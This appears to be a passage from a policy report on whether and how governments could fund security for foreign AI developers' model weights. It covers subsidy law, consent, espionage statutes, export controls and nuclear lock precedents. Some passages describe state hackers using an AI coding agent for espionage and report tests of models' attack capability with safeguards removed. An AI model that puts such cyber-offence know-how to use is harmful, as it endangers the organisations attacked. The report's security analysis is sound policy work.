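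Secrecy could hurt the recipient as well. If the US government classified its help and refused to answer questions, the Commission could decide the case on the facts it had. The regulation preserves EU member states' rights under Article 346, which the United States cannot invoke. A developer that accepts secret aid should settle beforehand what it may tell the Commission.

Cleary Gottlieb's *The EU’s First FSR Review* (2026) says the Commission intends to adopt lighter notification rules in 2027, including higher thresholds for mergers.

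### Britain's exemption for national security

Britain replaced EU State aid law with the Subsidy Control Act in 2022. Shoosmiths' *Subsidy Control Act 2022* notes that the Act covers not only grants but also goods and services that a public body supplies on better terms than the market, so free testing could be a subsidy. The public body decides for itself whether a subsidy meets seven principles, one of which is that the benefits must outweigh the harm, and it does not need a regulator's permission. For some large subsidies it must first ask the Subsidy Advice Unit, part of the competition authority, for a report, but the unit cannot block the subsidy.

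Most of these requirements do not apply to small subsidies. The explanatory notes to the *Subsidy Control Act 2022* give the limit as £315,000 over three financial years. The public body must still follow the rules on publishing the award.

Section 45 matters more for AI. As *Part 3 Exemptions* shows, its single sentence lifts the subsidy control requirements from any subsidy given "for the purpose of safeguarding national security". It sets no maximum, does not mention weapons and does not require the recipient to be British, so it could cover the hypothetical British offer to an American developer. It is much wider than the exemption in Article 346. A minister would have a good argument that it covers paying to protect a frontier model from a hostile intelligence service.

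The purpose of the subsidy would still matter. If officials described a grant as support for British technology and mentioned security only in the last paragraph, a competitor might persuade a judge that national security was not its real purpose. A grant for ordinary office alarms would be harder to defend than one for defences against foreign states. These limits are untested for AI, and judges usually give ministers considerable discretion on national security.

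The exemption also applies only under British law. Britain has separate commitments on subsidies in its trade agreement with the EU and at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which CMS's *Expert Guide to the UK Subsidy Control Rules* (2025) describes as part of the reason for the Act. The EU agreement has its own security exception. Because Britain is outside the EU, the European Commission could treat British funding for a developer that sells in the EU as a foreign subsidy, even if section 45 exempts it. The American government's consent would be a separate matter.

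### World trade rules

The WTO's subsidy agreement covers trade in goods. It bans subsidies that depend on exports or on using domestic goods, and it lets a country challenge other subsidies that harm its industries. A country can also put an extra duty on subsidised imports. These rules don't fit a company that sells an AI model's answers over the internet. Queries to the model don't pass through customs, so there is nothing on which to charge the duty. The EU cited this gap as a reason for its Foreign Subsidies Regulation, noting that WTO disputes over foreign subsidies were limited to goods.

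The WTO also has an agreement on services, but it has few rules on subsidies. In the 1990s, WTO members recognised that subsidies could distort trade in services and promised to negotiate rules, but they have not agreed on any. A country that has promised equal treatment for foreign suppliers of a particular service may still have to include them in its subsidies, unless it reserved the right to exclude them, as many did. It is also unsettled whether some downloaded software is a good or a service.

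The goods rules matter more for hardware. If a government paid a chipmaker to develop a secure AI chip and the chipmaker exported it cheaply, another country could complain. A government could also break the rules by accident. Suppose it pays for a data centre on condition that the developer buys domestically made security chips, because officials don't trust foreign ones. The WTO agreement bans subsidies with that condition, even if the recipient sells a service. The EU's block exemption also excludes aid that depends on using domestic products.

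Lawyers disagree about whether the subsidy agreement covers a government that pays a company abroad, because the agreement refers to a contribution by a government "within the territory of a Member".

A country accused of breaking WTO rules could invoke a security exception. The main agreements on goods and services let a member take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, in circumstances that include war "or other emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that each country judges this for itself. In 2019 a WTO panel disagreed in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, holding that it could check whether an emergency existed. Constant espionage in peacetime might not count as one. The subsidy agreement has no security exception, and it is unclear whether the one for goods applies to subsidies. A government would rarely need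 the exception to subsidize AI services anyway, because the subsidy rules barely cover them.

### No American equivalent

The United States has no general law requiring the government to weigh a subsidy's effect on competition before paying it. Grier reports that the Commission's 2026 review found no regime comparable to EU State aid control in either the United States or China. American states and cities regularly compete for data centres by offering tax breaks that would need approval in Europe.

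Other American laws still limit these subsidies. An agency needs money from Congress and legal authority to spend it for that purpose. A competitor that lost out could sometimes ask a court to overturn an award as arbitrary or unlawful, but the court would consider whether the agency had followed the law, not whether a grant to OpenAI had left Anthropic worse off.

A research tool that the government publishes for everyone raises the fewest problems under any of these regimes, because support normally counts as a subsidy only if it favours particular companies or industries. However, a tool that only frontier developers can use may still favour one industry in practice, and the government's payment to the company that builds it may itself be a subsidy. An open tender at a market price would largely solve the second problem.

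The table applies each regime to three kinds of help: a €100 million grant for one developer's secure data centre, free attack testing by a state agency, and a research tool free to any company. "Untested" marks conclusions on which there appears to be no ruling involving AI.

| Regime and donor | €100 million grant | Free attack testing | Shared research tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU State aid rules; a member state pays | Almost certainly aid, so it needs approval before payment; the public-task argument is weak for a building (untested) | Probably a public task if it relies on secret intelligence; otherwise likely aid, and exempt up to €300,000 over three years (untested) | Probably no aid to users if open to all businesses (untested); research aid to the builder may be exempt up to €25–55 million |
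| Article 346; a member state pays | Unlikely to cover a general commercial model; stronger for a military one (untested) | May let the state withhold secret findings, but does not exempt the help by itself (untested) | Unlikely to apply to a tool with civilian uses (untested) |
| Foreign Subsidies Regulation; the US pays a developer active in the EU | Probably a foreign subsidy; notified only with a large merger or public contract, but open to investigation (untested) | Can count as a subsidy; unlikely to distort the market if all such aid stays within €4 million over three years (untested) | Probably not a foreign subsidy if open to every industry (untested) |
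| UK Subsidy Control Act; Britain pays | Exempt if the purpose is national security; otherwise the seven principles apply (untested for AI) | Same exemption; otherwise largely exempt within the £315,000 limit (untested for AI) | Probably no subsidy to users if open to all; the builder may need an exemption (untested) |
| WTO rules; any member pays | Barely reach an AI service, unless the grant requires domestic goods (untested) | Barely reach it (untested) | Could apply if the tool is a traded good, such as a chip, and the aid favours its maker (untested) |
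| US domestic law; the US pays | No general subsidy test; needs funds and authority from Congress | No general subsidy test; the agency needs legal authority | No general subsidy test; needs funds and authority from Congress |

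## Host-government consent and the routes aid can take

A donor state that wants to protect a company abroad usually needs the company to accept the help and the host government to allow it. No state appears to have paid to protect a foreign developer's weights, so the rules come mostly from laws that governments wrote for other purposes.

### Why the company's agreement is not enough

The company's permission is necessary because it controls the weights, the network and the staff. Breaking into a computer without the owner's permission is a crime in most countries, whatever the motive. The main American hacking law exempts authorised work by American police and intelligence agencies, but not by foreign ones. British state hackers who tested an American developer's security without its permission would therefore be breaking American law, even if they reported their findings to the company.

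A company can waive only its own rights. Laws on espionage, official secrets and exports protect the country, so a developer cannot set them aside by signing a contract with a foreign donor. The host government also has practical reasons to want a say. It may be running its own operation against the same attackers, or it may not want foreign officials to learn which models its armed forces use.

### Britain's access to American models

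Britain and the United States have come closest to a working arrangement. In April 2024 their AI safety institutes signed a memorandum agreeing to share information and exchange staff, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. The British AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* also lists joint tests and shared access to models.

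The British body, now called the AI Security Institute, has since worked with CAISI, its American counterpart, to help OpenAI and Anthropic find and fix vulnerabilities. The companies took part voluntarily and gave the British institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards. This was security help from a state to foreign companies, but it aimed to improve the models' safeguards. Protecting the weights would mean letting the British see how a company's network and buildings work.

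In 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could interrupt such work. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. It had worked with the British institute to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so British testers presumably lost access too.

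Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* reports that the government lifted the order within three weeks and that Anthropic planned to start restoring access on 1 July.

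A second interruption followed in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American officials had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Officials wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. The administration reportedly reversed the request in October (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*).

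After the reversal, developers may share models with Britain, at least for now, which partly answers Conner's question about whether they may share them with foreign states. Anthropic appears to have followed both the June measure, which was a legal order, and the September one, which was only a request. A donor planning a multi-year security project would need a firmer assurance, because an order like the one in June could force its engineers to leave the site before they finish installing the defences.

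### When accepting help could be a crime

British law shows why a company should ask its own government before it accepts help from a foreign intelligence service. Section 17 of the *National Security Act 2023* makes it an offence, punishable by up to 14 years in prison, to accept a material benefit from such a service if the recipient knows, or ought to know, where it came from. Benefits can include information, so the offence could cover a developer in London that accepts a free warning about Chinese hackers from the NSA.

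The offence does not cover reasonable payment for goods or services, but this exception would not apply to a free warning, which is not payment for anything. Sending the warning through another company would not help, because the Act covers indirect benefits. The developer's best defence would be that it acted under an agreement or arrangement with the British state. If it produces enough evidence of this, prosecutors must disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt.

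Section 3 of the *National Security Act 2023* applies to what the donor learns. Under it, a person also commits an offence by doing something likely to give a foreign intelligence service material help with its activities in the United Kingdom, again if the person knows or ought to know this. Such help can include giving the service information or access. The offence could cover a developer that showed NSA testers around its London network, but the same defence of an agreement with the British state is available.

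British police are unlikely to raid a company for taking advice from an ally. The Home Office's *National Security Act factsheet* (2023) says that the benefits offence in section 17 targets cases with "no legitimate basis". But the section contains no general exception for legitimate help, so a careful lawyer would still ask for the British government's written agreement. That is easy to get when the donor is the United States, but it would be much harder for a donor that Britain distrusts.

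The definition of a foreign intelligence service covers any body whose functions include intelligence work for a foreign power, which clearly includes the NSA. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, is separate from the country's spy services, so its help might not raise the same problem. A donor can reduce the legal risk by sending civilian specialists, although they may know less about how the best state hackers work.

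Britain may soon have a wider law. *Note on Receipt of Information* (2026), by the Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation, describes a bill that would create a similar offence of accepting benefits from bodies the government designates.

Other countries have similar laws. In the United States, a person who acts as an agent of a foreign government must generally notify the Attorney General first, though the law exempts diplomats and officials whom their government publicly acknowledges. China's counter-espionage law, widened in 2023, covers the unauthorised supply of documents and data that bear on national security. A Chinese developer that let American officials examine its defences without Beijing's approval would be taking a serious risk.

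### Secrets, investment and personal data

A donor government usually shares classified intelligence with a foreign company only under an agreement with the host government, which promises to protect the material and vouches for the people who will read it. Without such an agreement, the donor could still send an unclassified version, known as a tearline.

Foreign help could also endanger a company's existing security clearances. American firms with facility clearances must report significant ties to foreign interests, and the government can suspend a clearance if it thinks those ties give a foreign state too much influence. Anthropic, for example, would be unwise to accept British money without checking how the Pentagon would treat it.

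A plain grant is not normally an investment, but a donor that wants something in return may face investment screening. American officials may review even a small stake in a company with sensitive technology if it comes with a board seat or access to unpublished technical information. British screening can also cover rights over technology, so a donor that wanted a licence to use the security tools it had paid for might need approval.

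Staff vetting raises a different problem because it relies on people's personal records. British and EU data protection laws restrict the use of criminal records and the transfer of personal data abroad. Employers cannot easily solve this with consent forms, because regulators doubt that employees consent freely when they might lose their jobs for refusing. The host government could check its own records and tell the company the result without sending the donor any files, but the donor would then have to trust the host's judgement.

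### The donor's own export limits

A donor may also need permission from its own export authorities. About 40 countries coordinate controls on sensitive civilian and military technology through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Their lists include some encryption equipment and some systems for delivering or controlling software that breaks into computers. Sharing a state red team's attack tools could therefore require permission, though supplying locks and fences rarely would.

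The donor government can usually license its own project, but its agencies may still refuse. American agencies already withhold some anti-tampering technology from American companies, and they would probably be more cautious with foreign companies. The donor may also need another country's permission. For example, if a British security device contains enough controlled American technology, Britain may need American permission to send it to France.

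Export controls can also restrict who may work with the aid inside the recipient company. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in California can count as exporting it to that employee's country. If the NSA gave a developer a controlled chip design, the company might need licences for some of its foreign engineers or have to keep them off the project. The June order on Anthropic's models applied the same principle to the whole foreign workforce. A developer that accepted help on these terms could lose the use of the people best able to install it.

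### Three countries and one set of weights

Suppose an American company keeps the weights of its next model in a rented data centre outside London, and France offers to pay for better protection. France would need to deal with two companies and two foreign governments. The table shows whose permission it would probably need. Nobody seems to have tested these rules on a case like this.

| Activity | American developer | British data-centre operator | United States | Britain |
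|---|---|---|---|---|
| French officials inspect the site | Yes, for its machines and encryption | Yes, for the building | Yes, if they will see controlled American technology | Yes, if they work for an intelligence service; advisable otherwise |
| France vets the staff | Yes, for its employees | Yes, for its technicians | Yes, for any check of American government records | Yes, for any check of British government records |
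| French state hackers attack the system | Yes | Yes, for any system it controls | Advisable, and probably necessary if they could copy the weights | Yes, if they work for an intelligence service; advisable otherwise |

Attack testing is the most difficult. The developer can let the French attack its accounts, but it cannot authorise them to pick the landlord's locks or break into the system that controls the doors. Other customers may keep machines in the building, and the testers must stay away from those unless their owners agree. A test limited to what the developer owns would miss some of the routes a real thief would use.

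France could simplify matters by paying a British firm to run the test and give its report only to the developer. The firm would still have to know whom it was working for. The British guidance in *A guide to the National Security Act 2023 for security professionals* tells firms to establish whether a client is part of a foreign power.

Moving the weights can create a new problem. Companies shift computing between data centres to save money or get newer chips, and a copy in Norway would add a third host government. France and the developer would do best to list the sites in their agreement and require notice before the weights go anywhere else.

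Under a 2024 scheme, the BIS, the US agency that administers export controls, can approve a foreign AI data centre to receive advanced American chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The operator must keep records, accept limits on how it uses the chips and let US officials review the site. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports that the operator's national government must also give assurances to the Commerce and State Departments.

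Washington briefly tried to extend this approach from chips to model weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in January 2025, added export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, companies from favoured countries could receive weights without a licence if the facility storing them met rules on physical protection, cybersecurity and staff. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework and planned to rescind it. The regulations still included the security guidelines in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*.

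Under both the chip scheme and the framework, the operator pays for security and gets access to American technology in return. The Cipher Brief suggested in 2025 that the new administration work with industry on similar requirements for models stored or trained abroad. A country that controls something the operator badly wants, as the United States does, may not need to offer cash, but few other donors are in that position.

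### Whoever tests the defences learns the weaknesses

A foreign team that tests a developer's defences learns how to get past them, and still knows this even if the developer keeps the written report. Britain might never use this knowledge against an American company, but it could leak from a British network, or a later government might decide to use it. The host government has the same worry, because the weaknesses of a developer that serves its military are partly its own.

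Fixing the flaws quickly is the best protection, since knowledge of a flaw is of little use once it is fixed. But some weaknesses take much longer to remove. The testers may learn which engineers have the most access, which supplier makes the security chips, or how the data centre gets its power, and these facts can stay true for years.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts the risks by the kind of access an outside assessor receives. Google, which has an obvious interest in what outsiders may see, supported the work for RUSI, a British defence think tank. One of the paper's recommendations is to limit how long access lasts. That stops a thief from getting in with an assessor's old login, but it doesn't protect information the assessor already knows.

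The donor and the developer could choose a neutral assessor, a private firm that neither controls. The firm would give the developer its full findings and tell the donor only whether the work met the agreed standard. Even a "fail" would reveal that the developer was vulnerable, so the firm should report to the donor on a fixed date, after the developer has had time for repairs. The firm's own government may be able to demand its files, which limits its neutrality. A firm that tested several developers would also be an attractive target for thieves, because it would hold records of weaknesses across the industry.

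The assessor should not be a regulator either. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it can enforce rules against them.

**Equipment the recipient can inspect.** A developer might fear that a donated device contains a backdoor for the donor. It could ask for ten identical devices, choose one at random to install and take the other nine apart. If the donor had tampered with one of the ten, the developer would have a 90 percent chance of opening it. If the donor had tampered with two or more, the developer would always open at least one. This works only if the developer can recognise tampering, which is difficult with a modern chip. The developer would also need to check later software updates, which could introduce new flaws.

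The donor government could publish plans for a secure data centre or the code for a security tool, and the developer could build its own version without revealing anything about its site to the donor. Attackers could read the plans too, but a good design should remain secure as long as its keys stay secret. The donor could not publish anything that would reveal how its own spies work.

**Training without site access.** The donor could build a mock data centre in its own country and teach the developer's engineers to defend it. The engineers would then apply the lessons to their own network without showing it to anyone. The donor would learn who the engineers were, and their questions might hint at weaknesses that worried them, but a site visit would reveal much more. However, the donor could not see whether the training had changed anything.

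These methods protect the recipient by limiting what the donor learns, which makes it harder for the donor to show taxpayers that their money bought any security. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites a similar exchange between rivals, the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site. Both sides had information to offer and to gain, and the task was narrow. A donor with no frontier developer cannot offer comparable access in return.

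### Four routes for the help

A donor could deal directly with the company, work through the host government, pay into an international fund, or develop tools and give them away. The ratings below are judgements based on the nuclear programmes and the laws involved, since nobody has tried most of these routes to protect AI weights.

| Route | Speed | Control of money | Secrecy | Consent | Upkeep |
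|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor to company | Fast to begin, if the host doesn't object | Donor can pay for each item on completion | Few people involved, but the donor may learn the weaknesses | Company, and usually the host for sensitive help | Company, under a contract |
| Donor to host government to company | Slow for buildings; fast for intelligence if the states already share it | Host shares control, so the donor needs audit rights | Host learns the weaknesses; the donor need not | Both permissions are part of the arrangement | Host can require it by law |
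| International fund | Slowest to set up | Members share control, though donors may attach conditions | More governments may see the reports | Host usually requests help; company must still agree | Uncertain after the grant ends |
| Free shared tools | Slow to develop, then quick to distribute | Donor controls nearly all the spending | Donor learns little; designs can't contain secrets | Usually little for published material; hardware may need export licences | Someone must fund updates |

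The direct route suits help that the company can use without giving the donor access, such as training or a cash grant for a named piece of equipment. It also gives the donor an enforceable contract, unlike the hospitals' promises. But the host may step in later, as Washington did twice with British access to models. A standing letter of consent from the host, listing the permitted kinds of help, would reduce that risk.

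Sharing intelligence through the host government may be safer and quicker. Britain and the United States already exchange secret intelligence. If British analysts learned of an attack on an American developer, they could tell the NSA, which could then warn the company. British officials would not have to learn anything about the company's defences. The NSA could still delay the warning or leave it out of a briefing, so Britain might ask for confirmation that the developer had received it.

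Money is more awkward on this route because if Britain gave Washington $200 million for developers' security, Washington could spend $200 million less of its own. This is the same crowding out as before, but the host government would keep the saving instead of the company. The host could also steer the money towards a favoured developer. After the Pentagon's conflict with Anthropic, a donor would want the agreement to specify which companies qualify and who decides. The umbrella agreement with Russia is a model for audit rights and limits on transfer, though the words "if possible" would be too weak for inspections.

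An international fund would be less useful for AI security than for nuclear security. The IAEA's fund can help many states with nuclear or radioactive material, while most frontier AI developers are in the United States and China. Governments might spend years agreeing on rules for a new fund that would serve about ten companies, and neither the US nor China is likely to let international staff map its developers' defences. The fund would make more sense if capable models spread to smaller companies in many countries. It could then start with training and equipment, leaving governments that trust each other to share secret intelligence.

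Shared tools avoid most of the consent problem. With some exceptions, American export rules do not apply to information freely available to the public, so publishing a security standard is much simpler than sending engineers abroad. Physical products such as protected chips still need export checks. Publishing tools does not guarantee that anyone will use them. Software also becomes dangerous when nobody fixes newly discovered flaws, so the donor should set aside money for updates before the first release.

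A sensible donor would probably begin with shared tools and training, send urgent warnings through the host government, and pay for work at the company's sites only after both the host government and the company had agreed in writing. This order postpones the most intrusive help until the parties have some experience of working together. The drawback is that published tools and training are weakest against the attackers SL5 is meant to stop, and those attackers are the reason for foreign help.

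### Security aid in proposed AI agreements

Proposals for international AI agreements rarely cover security aid, and none appears to offer funding for a private developer's defences. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) is the closest in spirit to the nuclear system. It proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor countries' AI regulation. The reward for joining would be access to advanced chips, which, under a supporting agreement, would be sold only to countries whose regulation the agency had certified.

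Belfield expects companies to turn to their own state's intelligence and security agencies for protection at SL4 and SL5. A developer whose government has weak agencies would gain little from this. Belfield's last proposal comes closer to aid across borders, with the United States and its allies jointly training frontier models in partnership with companies, at sites with extensive security. Allied governments might then help pay to protect American companies' work, but as partners in a joint project rather than as outside donors.

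Other proposals focus on information and common methods. A 2024 Hoover Institution paper argues that the United States should plan for the intelligence and defence needs of a coalition, since allied leaders will put their own countries first. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the United States to use its talks with China to draft guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify them. It also wants national AI institutes to develop verification methods together. This could help governments check each other's promises, but verifying that a company has slowed its research is different from protecting its weights from theft.

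The existing US–UK memorandum could be a starting point for security assistance, because officials on both sides already know each other and the companies. The two governments would need to add rules for entering sites, handling security weaknesses and consulting the host government before anyone attacks a network. The events of June and September also suggest adding a notice period before either government cuts off access, with an exception for emergencies.

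A broader agreement looks unlikely soon. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a grand strategic agreement on AI between the United States and Europe as unfeasible for now. The EU has not joined Pax Silica, the American initiative to keep China from controlling parts of the AI supply chain, although Sweden and Greece have signed up individually. *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* (Giambertoni, 2026), a RAND report, calls European doubts about depending on the United States a legitimate response to an unequal relationship. A European government with those doubts might accept a published American design for a secure data centre but refuse to let American officials inspect the finished building.

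## When a donor protects another country's leading AI company

Even when the company and both governments consent, a donor must decide whether protecting a foreign developer serves its own interests. The developer may compete with the donor's companies, and its government may be spending heavily to help it win. No state appears to have protected another country's AI company yet, so the nearest evidence is how governments now back their own AI companies and how the United States once decided whether to share locks for nuclear weapons with its rivals.

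### Why a donor might pay

A model stolen in one country can be used to harm people in any other. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, from finding software flaws to sorting stolen data. Anthropic could see the campaign and cut the spies off because they were using its service. If they had been running stolen weights on their own machines, no developer would have been monitoring their activity.

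Attacks like this are cheap to repeat. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public models could get more than halfway through a simulated attack on a company, with a full attempt costing about £65. By July, the strongest closed models, without their usual safeguards, could get through all of a simulated corporate network in six or seven out of ten attempts.

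If a company in Paris or Seoul had a model as dangerous as OpenAI's but protected it only at SL2, American spending to raise OpenAI to SL4 would mostly lead thieves to target the foreign company instead. The United States might then gain more by paying for better security at that company than by strengthening OpenAI's further. This argument holds only if the foreign model is about as capable as the American one.

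### Why it might refuse

Security aid can replace money that the company would have spent anyway, and a developer with spare cash usually wants more computing power. Cohere, based in Toronto, has promised the Canadian government to commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030. A foreign grant for Cohere's security would make that promise easier to keep.

Protection helps a company even when it doesn't free up money, because competitors lose the chance to buy or copy a stolen model. If the host government treats the company as a national champion, the donor is also supporting that country's industrial policy. Fortune (2026) describes a group of "middle powers", including Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, that want alternatives to American and Chinese AI. An American official would have to explain to Congress why taxpayers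 should protect companies that promote themselves as non-American.

Other donors may want the same company to succeed. A British ministry worried about depending on two or three American companies gains another supplier if Cohere does well.

### Weighing the harms

A grant is worth making if the expected harm it prevents is greater than its cost plus the harm from any company money it frees:

(p₀ − p₁) × D > G + k × F

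- p₀ is the probability that someone steals the weights if the donor does nothing, and p₁ is the probability with the aid.
- D is the harm that a theft would do to the donor, beyond what the thief could do with a model that anyone can download.
- G is the grant.
- F is the company's own money that the grant frees.
- k is the harm to the donor from each freed dollar. It depends on how the company spends the money and on relations between the two countries.

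A donor can easily overestimate D, which excludes the company's own losses and any harm to other countries that the donor doesn't care about. It can also overestimate how much its funding lowers the probability of theft, since thieves may steal another company's weights instead.

Without aid, the invented developer from the crowding-out calculation spends $216 million on security and has a 6.32 percent chance of theft. A theft would cost the rest of the world $45 billion. Suppose the donor bears $20 billion of that. A $400 million gift lowers the probability to 4.00 percent and saves the donor about $465 million in expected harm, but it also frees the developer's entire $216 million security budget for other uses. If the donor instead pays half of every security bill, the probability falls to 4.47 percent and the donor saves about $370 million in expected harm. This costs the donor $174 million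 and frees only $43 million of the developer's budget.

The values of k in the table are also invented. "Full cost" means the donor's payment plus the harm from freed money.

| Developer's home country | Harm per freed dollar | Full cost of the gift | Full cost of paying half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | $0.10 | $422 million | $178 million |
| Neutral state | $0.50 | $508 million | $195 million |
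| Rival | $2.00 | $832 million | $259 million |
| **Expected harm avoided** | | **$465 million** | **$370 million** |

The gift is worthwhile only in the ally's case, and only if each dollar it frees does less than about 30 cents of harm. Paying half is worthwhile in all three cases, so how the donor pays can matter as much as where the company is based.

The result for the rival is too favourable, though, because the formula leaves out how the protection benefits the company. Paying half lowers the developer's expected loss by about $93 million, and a donor may not want a rival's developer to keep its lead. Better defences also keep out the donor's own spies. If the donor counts both effects as harms, the $111 million margin could easily disappear.

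A neutral state is the hardest case to judge, because k may change after the donor has paid. A government that buys American chips today may sell AI services to China's armed forces in three years, and the donor cannot take back what it has taught the company's engineers.

Small donors will rarely pass the test alone. If a theft would cost Denmark $1 billion, the $400 million gift would save it about $23 million. Several threatened countries could split the cost, although each would rather let the others pay.

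### Mistral, Cohere and the Korean teams

The companies most likely to receive such aid already have governments behind them, and they publish many of their best models.

| Developer | State backing | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, France | Investments by France's public investment bank, by Luxembourg and by a fund with EU money | Published, including its flagship |
| Cohere, Canada | Up to C$1.6 billion from the Canadian government | Published for Command A+, its May 2026 model |
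| LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, South Korea | A state-backed competition, with a separate 4.7 trillion won programme planned for 2027 | Published for earlier models in the competition |

Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of about €21 billion. Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D* (2026) lists Samsung as the lead investor and Bpifrance, the French public bank, as one of many others. American investors such as Nvidia also took part, so an American grant to Mistral would partly benefit American shareholders.

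Mistral's weights don't stay secret for long. On 6 October the company opened a preview of Mistral Large 4, its largest model, and at the end of the month, after three more weeks of training, it published the weights as promised. A donor that had paid to guard the model would have bought some months of secrecy during training and a few weeks after the preview opened. Mistral says the model refuses 97 percent of malicious hacking requests, but anyone who downloads the weights can try to train it to stop refusing.

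A thief would also gain little from stealing a model that is no better than the ones already free to download. In July, British and American government testers compared Moonshot's open model, Kimi K3, with the leading closed ones. On 41 tasks that involved attacking flaws in a browser component, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code. The best closed models did so on about 20 tasks on average. Most of the harm from theft comes from that gap in capability, so D is large for the best closed models and small for a model close to the best open ones. On present evidence, a grant to guard Mistral's weights would probably fail the test, even though France is an ally of most plausible donors.

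That could change if Mistral's business does. *French AI Mistral raises $3.5 bn amidst strategy shift* (Oman Observer, 2026) describes Mistral's plan to build data centres, including some in France and Sweden, where other organisations can run AI. A foreign government whose ministries use those sites might want to protect them. It would then be paying to protect its own data, which is easier to justify than paying to guard a model that Mistral is about to give away.

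Cohere looks similar for now. In May 2026 it released Command A+, which VentureBeat notes was its first model under such a permissive licence. That could change with Canada's new investment, which will let Cohere develop "far more advanced models", according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). If one of those models were dangerous and Cohere did not release its weights, the security of those weights would matter to other countries.

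The Canadian government would have the strongest reason to pay for Cohere's security, since it would be protecting its own investment of up to about US$1.14 billion (converted by Chang, 2026, in *Canada invests CAD1.6 billion in Cohere to build AI independence*). The published commitments cover jobs, computing, research and Cohere's Canadian headquarters, but not protecting its model weights. Canada could add a security standard to a later stage of the investment before anyone asked a foreign donor for help.

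In August 2026 the South Korean government cut its national model competition to three teams, dropping the start-up Motif despite strong benchmark results (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). It expects to choose two finalists in February 2027. A separate frontier programme should begin the following month (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

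The frontier programme is the one a donor might care about. The state plans to invest 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion, and companies must match it with private money. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that the aim is to compete with leading Chinese open-source models, so the developers will probably publish the model's weights. If the model is strong enough to keep closed, the United States might want to help guard it, particularly against North Korean hackers, who have stolen billions of dollars in cryptocurrency and could use a model that finds software flaws.

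None of these companies is a strong candidate today. For almost every donor outside the United States, the foreign weights most worth protecting belong to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but they need the money least.

### Sharing nuclear locks with rivals

The United States has faced a similar question about nuclear weapons. A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that stops a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons in Europe in 1962. A rogue Soviet officer could have started a war as easily as a rogue American one, so American officials wanted Soviet weapons to have locks too.

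American officials shared the idea of the locks more readily than the engineering. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. The Soviet Union could then build its own without seeing how the American ones fitted into a warhead. Cooperation went further after the Cold War, and in 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to exchange unclassified technical information on keeping warheads safe and secure.

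The United States shared less with China and Pakistan. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Clinton administration had declined to share PAL technology with China in the early 1990s, for fear of revealing too much about American weapons. The Bush administration had the same fear when it considered offering the locks to Pakistan after 2001, so it instead spent almost $100 million on other help for Pakistan's nuclear security, including helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material. Pakistani officials also worried that an American device inside a warhead might contain a hidden switch to disable the weapon.

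RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives another reason for withholding the locks from Pakistan. American officials thought that a country with better control over its weapons might keep them more ready for use, which could make war more likely overall. The AI equivalent would be a country's armed forces using a model in more dangerous settings because it was better protected.

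Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist who has compared these cases, thinks it matters a lot whether the two countries' experts already knew each other. Governments can share a simple idea in a speech, but specialists have to explain a complicated device in person, and they are reluctant to do so with strangers. For the same reason, RAND recommends that American AI experts build relationships with Chinese ones before either government needs something specific.

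The United States found it easier to share civilian nuclear security with China than weapon locks. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) remembers the Chinese as latecomers who were "eager to learn". In the 1990s, laboratories from both countries worked together on guarding and accounting for nuclear material, until American accusations of Chinese espionage ended the programme. The governments tried again in 2011, agreeing to create a nuclear security centre near Beijing where staff could train and test equipment away from any working weapons site.

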